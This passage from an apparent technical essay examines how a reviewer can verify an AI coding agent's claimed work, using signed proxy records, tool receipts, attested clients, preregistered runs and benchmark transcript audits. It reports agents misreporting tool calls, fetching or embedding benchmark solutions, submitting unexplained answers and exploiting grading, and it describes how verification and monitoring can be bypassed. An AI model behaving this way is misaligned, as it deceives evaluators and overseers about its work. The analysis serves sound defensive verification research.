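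Most of the designs behind this evidence protect an honest client from a dishonest proxy. Guan's AEX defines the verifier as the party that receives the response and holds the original request, and it places the adversary on the network or in the software between client and provider. The small programs that check AEGIS quotes and sign-c signatures also run beside the client. They help a developer who fears tampering, but one who wants to mislead the reviewer can let such a program approve one edit and then apply a different one.

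To accept the note about the fixed test on the basis of the messages, the reviewer has to assume that the client did what the responses specified, that the tool results are true, that no other model helped, that nobody picked this run out of many, and that the named agent program was using the key. Any of these assumptions can be false even when every record is valid.

### Whether the client followed the response

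A developer can ignore a file edit that the model returns, write a different fix by hand, and have the client report that the edit succeeded. The proxy accurately records and signs both the model's response and the client's report, even though the client never made the model's edit.

When the work ends in a patch, the reviewer can check for this herself by applying the recorded edits in order to the old version of the code and comparing the result with the patch she received. If they match exactly, the model's responses contain everything in the patch, and it hardly matters who typed it in. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a tool that reformats code, so she also has to rerun any recorded command that changes files. The check covers only the final files, so it would not reveal an extra command that left no trace in the patch.

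She also needs to know that the records belong to this patch. Hu, Hu and colleagues warn in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) that a citation and an execution trace can both be valid and still come from different runs or different versions of a source. A developer could attach the genuine records of one bug fix to the patch for another. Hu and colleagues tie each claim to its exact place in the agent's output, the steps that led to it and the version of the source the agent used. A note about a fixed test should likewise identify the session, the starting version of the code and the response that contains the edit.

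Agents also misreport their actions without a developer's help. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had named Ashburn. The paper's system catches such errors by wrapping the agent's tools and shell and watching the file system. The agent can read the resulting logs but can't change them. The logs are therefore good evidence even if the agent is confused or malicious, but whoever builds the agent's container can leave the wrappers out.

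### Tool results as the client's own statements

A signed request that contains "1 passed" proves that the client sent those words. The developer may never have run the test, or may have run a weaker version.

A signature on a tool result, like one on a transcript, would reveal later edits but not a result that was false from the start. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a scheme that compensates users when an agent breaks a promise. It relies on a record of each tool call, including its "reported result", and the paper acknowledges that the scheme can check only what these records expose.

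In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime, the part of the client that executes tools, signs a receipt for each tool call. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a result it invented. But the company that operates the runtime does have the key, so the receipts offer no defence against a compromised operator, as *Notarized Agents* points out. The receipts are signed with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a signature, so a reviewer who could check them could also forge them.

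*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) claims that an agent can't perform an operation undetected, because every tool call must pass through a layer that signs it. That holds only if there is no other way to reach the tools, but a developer can call them directly from a second terminal window.

A record can still expose some false claims. If the agent's last message is "the test now passes" but the client reported no test result after the final edit, the client's own account doesn't support the claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) applies a similar rule automatically. It marks a run as fabricated if the final answer asserts a tool result but the logs contain no tool output. The researchers compared the rule with two language-model judges on 734 wrong answers that involved no tool call, but treat the comparison as provisional until people have labelled the answers.

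For a single failing test, the reviewer is better off running her own copy of the test on the old code and again on the patched code. This shows whether the test failed before and passes now, without requiring her to trust anyone's signature. Signed results are worth the trouble for things she can't repeat, such as a command on a live server or a test that takes days.

### A separate service that runs the tools

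The client would have much less room to misreport if it didn't run the tools at all. Suppose a separate service keeps the working copy of the code, and the client can edit or test it only by sending the service a tool call. The service handles each call in four steps:

1. It verifies the proxy's signature on the model's response and finds the call in that response.
2. It checks that nobody has already used this call.
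3. It runs the command on its own copy of the files.
4. It signs the result and returns it to the client.

Let ρ be the proxy's record, *c* the tool call, *o* its output, and *F* and *F*′ the files before and after. The service signs

σ = Sign(service's private key, *H*(ρ) ‖ *H*(*c*) ‖ *H*(*F*) ‖ *H*(*o*) ‖ *H*(*F*′)).

The reviewer can now trace the work from a response to a command, then to the command's output, and then to the next request, where the tool result must equal *o*. She takes the patch from the service's final copy of the files, so a fix the developer typed elsewhere can't get into the patch without passing through a model's response.

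The file hashes are necessary because the same `pytest` command can fail, then pass after the files change. In Sello, the protocol in *Notarized Agents*, the called service signs hashes of a call's input and output, along with a status. Sello doesn't require a hash of the files, but a service could put one in an optional field.

Two systems from 2026 have parts of this design. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* describes a separate runtime that executes a high-risk call only if the call carries a valid token. A later version accepts each token only once, and in a test it rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token. The test ran in one process, so a service spread over several machines would still need a shared list of used tokens.

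*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) deals with a tool whose definition changes after the model has chosen it. For each tool, a gateway signs a credential that includes a hash of the tool's description, and the client's side attaches it to the call. This ties the call to the definition the model received, but assumes the client's side is trustworthy. Neither system checks that the call came from a signed response.

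The service also needs a signature that it can verify. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to oversee models in use, found that of the three providers it examined closely, two offer some protection for the integrity of tool calls. According to the survey, provenance that a third party can verify is a stronger form of protection, but nobody has deployed it. Until that changes, the service has to rely on the proxy's signature.

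Even with all of this in place, the reviewer can't conclude that the command originated with the model. The client writes the prompt and can instruct the model to repeat a command word for word. That instruction would appear in the request, so she has to read the requests as well as the responses.

She must also trust whoever runs the service. If the developer's company runs it, the signed results are again the company's statements about itself, unless the service runs attested code. Sello assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest and recommends comparing receipts from several, though a coding agent that does everything through one shell gives her only one receipt for each action. Sello's receipts took about 0.45 ms each to create, but the paper puts adoption in 2026 at zero, because services have no reason of their own to issue them.

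### Whether another model contributed

Suppose the developer gets a fix from a different model on a phone, pastes it into the prompt and asks the named model to apply it. The named model returns an edit that matches the patch. The record is accurate, but the other model found the solution. The reviewer could notice this because the pasted code appears in the signed request. She would be less likely to notice if the developer had written only a precise hint.

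Public benchmarks have had the same problem with answers from outside the recorded work. Terminal-Bench tests agents that work in a terminal, and its *leaderboard integrity update* lists several cases. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent program. Another company's agent downloaded solutions from the internet and wrote them into an instruction file at the start of a task.

An agent can also submit a correct answer when the transcript shows no source for it. In *Permission Denied* (2026), one task required an agent to download a dataset and count its tokens. The download failed with an access error, and the transcript contained no successful download or count. The agent still submitted the expected number, 79586, and the benchmark's checker accepted it. The researchers think the model may have memorised the answer, but the transcript isn't enough to determine where it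 came from.

No record from a proxy can rule out help from elsewhere, since the proxy has nothing to sign for a call that bypasses it. LLM Attested's *Run cards for captured model work* describes signed summaries of model use, intended for events such as programming contests, and notes that a card doesn't prove the participant used no other model, account, browser, phone or laptop, even if an attested gateway captured the recorded calls.

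The reviewer can get stronger evidence by running the test like an exam. She chooses a bug the team has never seen, releases it only when the run begins, and has the agent work in a closed sandbox under a short time limit, which leaves little opportunity to find a solution elsewhere. This is a good way to test an agent before buying it, but it can't be applied to a patch that already exists.

### Selection among runs

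Suppose the agent fixes a certain kind of bug in 20% of runs. If the developer runs it ten times and the runs are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The developer can then show the reviewer one genuine, complete, fully signed success, and leave out the failures.

| Chance that one run succeeds | At least one success in 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 30 runs |
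|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

How much the failed attempts matter depends on the claim. If the claim is only that this patch fixes this bug, they are irrelevant and the reviewer can judge the patch. If the company uses the record to sell the agent, they matter a great deal. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports from its tests of coding agents that a few attempts are enough to pick a good piece of work, provided that someone first checks that it follows the rules, but that ranking agents takes tens of runs.

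A selected success can reveal almost nothing about how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the agent succeeds 20% or 80% of the time. If the team had committed to a single run beforehand, a success would be 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely from the better agent. If the team chose the best of ten runs, the better agent would almost certainly have a success to show, but the weaker one would too about 89% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1/0.89 = 1.12.

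Selection has also affected public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the final version's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release.

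Readers can't subtract the advantage of repeated attempts, because outsiders don't know how many there were or how similar they were. The 89% figure assumes independent runs. If the agent always fixed one-fifth of bugs and never fixed the others, ten attempts at a randomly chosen bug would still give only a 20% chance of at least one success.

Retesting the best-scoring version of an agent shows how much of its lead was luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) compared an original coding agent with five changed versions. The best version succeeded in 25 of 96 runs and the original in 19. In a larger, registered test on different tasks, the same version succeeded in 62 of 288 runs and the original in 63. The winner of another comparison also lost its small lead when retested, with 101 successes to the original's 103 in 512 runs each. A third winner stayed ahead, with 118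 successes to 97.

The remedy is for the team to tell an outside registry, before the runs start, which task, starting code, agent version and model it will use, how many runs it will make, and when it will stop. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the general case for this. Without registration, researchers can change the model, the prompt or the sampling settings until they get the result they want, stop as soon as they have it, or switch to a different measure of success.

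The registration has to define a run precisely. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations and, with five runs of each, 60 results. Picking the best single run out of 60 gives many more chances to get lucky than picking the configuration with the best average out of 12.

The registration should also include the scoring rule. *Rollout Cards* (2026) rescored a fixed set of submissions to MLE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, and the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% when only gold medals counted as a pass.

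Registration works better if software reports every run automatically. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, a program that wraps a researcher's command and has an outside service sign a record of the run. The program notifies the service when a run ends, even if the run fails or is interrupted, so the final record shows how many runs took place and how many the researcher kept.

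Keita and Homan acknowledge that runs made outside the program remain hidden. A team could rehearse in private and register only the last run. Rehearsing alone wouldn't improve that run's 20% chance of success, but the team could reuse a solution found in rehearsal. This is another reason to use a fresh task. The team could also register ten single runs separately and show only one, so the reviewer should ask the registry for everything the team registered. The reviewer then depends on the registry to keep failed runs, which a log with witnesses can help enforce.

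Estimating the agent's success rate precisely also takes many registered runs. If the agent succeeds in 2 of 10, the best estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 56%.

### Whether the key belongs to the named program

The proxy's records tie each request to a key but don't establish which program sent it. The developer could have used the coding agent's key in an ordinary chat program, worked out the fix over an hour of conversation, and described the result as the work of an autonomous agent. The client name in a request doesn't prove which program was used, because the client writes it. *Beyond Training* describes the account behind a request as what providers themselves can verify.

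A conversation would probably look different from an agent's session. It would have irregular pauses, and it would contain typed questions instead of tool results. The reviewer could ask about these signs, but a program that imitated the agent wouldn't show them.

Linking the key to a program requires remote attestation of the client itself. The client would run in an enclave or an attested virtual machine, create its key there and never release it, and the proxy would accept only requests authenticated with that key. If the test runner and the code were in the same sandbox, the attestation would also be good evidence that the client followed the responses and reported real results.

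In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026) built something close to this for agents on phones and similar devices. They put the agent, the model and the outside applications into separate virtual machines, each with its own attestation. In tests on a prototype, the design took less than 5.15% longer to run than ordinary processes. They used a prototype because no commercial hardware supported the Arm technology that the design uses.

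AgenTEE protects the companies that supply the agent and the model from the device's operating system and from each other. The user's input still arrives through the ordinary operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own devices, and they leave other cases out of scope. But in the running case, the user is the developer whom the reviewer wants to check. If the developer gave an attested client a misleading prompt or a doctored repository, the client would process it as the audited code specifies and sign an accurate record of the result. The reviewer should therefore supply the starting code herself, or at least require its hash in the evidence.

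The agent's shell commands must also be unable to change the client, or the measurement taken at the start will no longer match what is running. Somebody has to audit the client's code, which is far longer than that of AEGIS's relay and changes with every release. The reviewer then has to trust that auditor and the hardware maker instead of the developer, and the hardware is still open to the usual physical attacks.

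Phones already have more limited client checks. With Apple's App Attest, an app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The app can then sign its requests with that key. Google's Play Integrity gives an app's server a verdict on whether the app is the version Google Play distributes and whether the device appears free of tampering.

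These services could help a company recognise its own mobile app, and they would make it harder to use a copied key in another program. They don't cover most coding agents, which run on laptops and servers. They also verify only the app, so a genuine app can still pass on a false test result that it received from another machine. The company would rely on Apple or Google to identify the program, and the tool results would remain unproven.

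### Transcripts of benchmark submissions

People who run benchmarks face the reviewer's problem on a larger scale, because companies submit scores from agents they ran themselves. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript of every successful attempt and uses an agent to check it for cheating. An attempt scores zero if the agent found the answer online, and Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission if the submitter altered the benchmark. For its version 2.1 leaderboard, Terminal-Bench also asks submitters to run each task five times. This limits how much a company can select among runs within a submission, but the company can still repeat the full set of runs and submit only the best set.

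Others have searched run transcripts that they held themselves. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts from five benchmarks. Automatic scans first flagged suspicious commands. If an agent had looked up old versions of the code, for example, the system compared that output with the agent's submission. A language model then read the whole transcript and decided whether the agent had earned the pass. Two of the researchers labelled 39 transcripts to check the method, which is a small sample for judging its accuracy. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, built a similar tool and found agents in its own tests using leaked solutions and exploiting weaknesses in the grading.

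This method works well against a dishonest agent when the evaluator controls the client and trusts the transcript, but much less well against a dishonest submitter, who can edit the transcript before sending it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks whether a benchmark's grading code reproduces a recorded score from the saved files, but false files can consistently reproduce a false score. *BenchShield* (2026) argues that a benchmark has to protect the whole interaction that leads to a score, not only the final answer.

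With signed records from a proxy, the benchmark's organisers could compare each model response in a submitted transcript with the signed one, so a submitter could no longer remove the response in which the model downloaded a solution unnoticed. The organisers could not check the tool results this way, so they should run the agent themselves when the score matters.

### Why partial evidence is still useful

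Records still have some value when the developer controls the client. Keita and Homan answer a similar objection to K-Veritas, that determined cheats will find a way around it. They agree, but reply that a signed record makes cheating harder, because a researcher who could otherwise fabricate a result with a text editor has to run real computation or compromise the operating system.

Faking a session adds less cost for a coding agent, because it takes only real calls to a model and some invented tool results. A short session may cost very little. The record's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how it limits the developer afterwards.

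Each request is fixed once the proxy has signed it and a witness has countersigned the log. A developer who invents a test result has to choose it before seeing the model's next response, and any later explanation has to fit all the earlier messages. If a customer finds a security weakness in the login code three months later, the developer might blame the model. That explanation fails if the signed response contains a safe version of the code, but the record supports it if the response contains the weakness. The reviewer can check this without trusting the client, because the question is only what the model sent.

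The reviewer can also use the signed messages to choose what to repeat. Suppose a session contains 40 test results and the developer invented 3 of them. She rebuilds the code at ten randomly chosen points from the recorded edits and runs the tests again. The chance that she picks at least one false result is

1 − (30 × 29 × 28)/(40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%.

A mismatch gives the reviewer a reason to investigate that result, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, since some tests give different results from one run to the next. The developer can't correct any invented results after learning which ones the reviewer chose.
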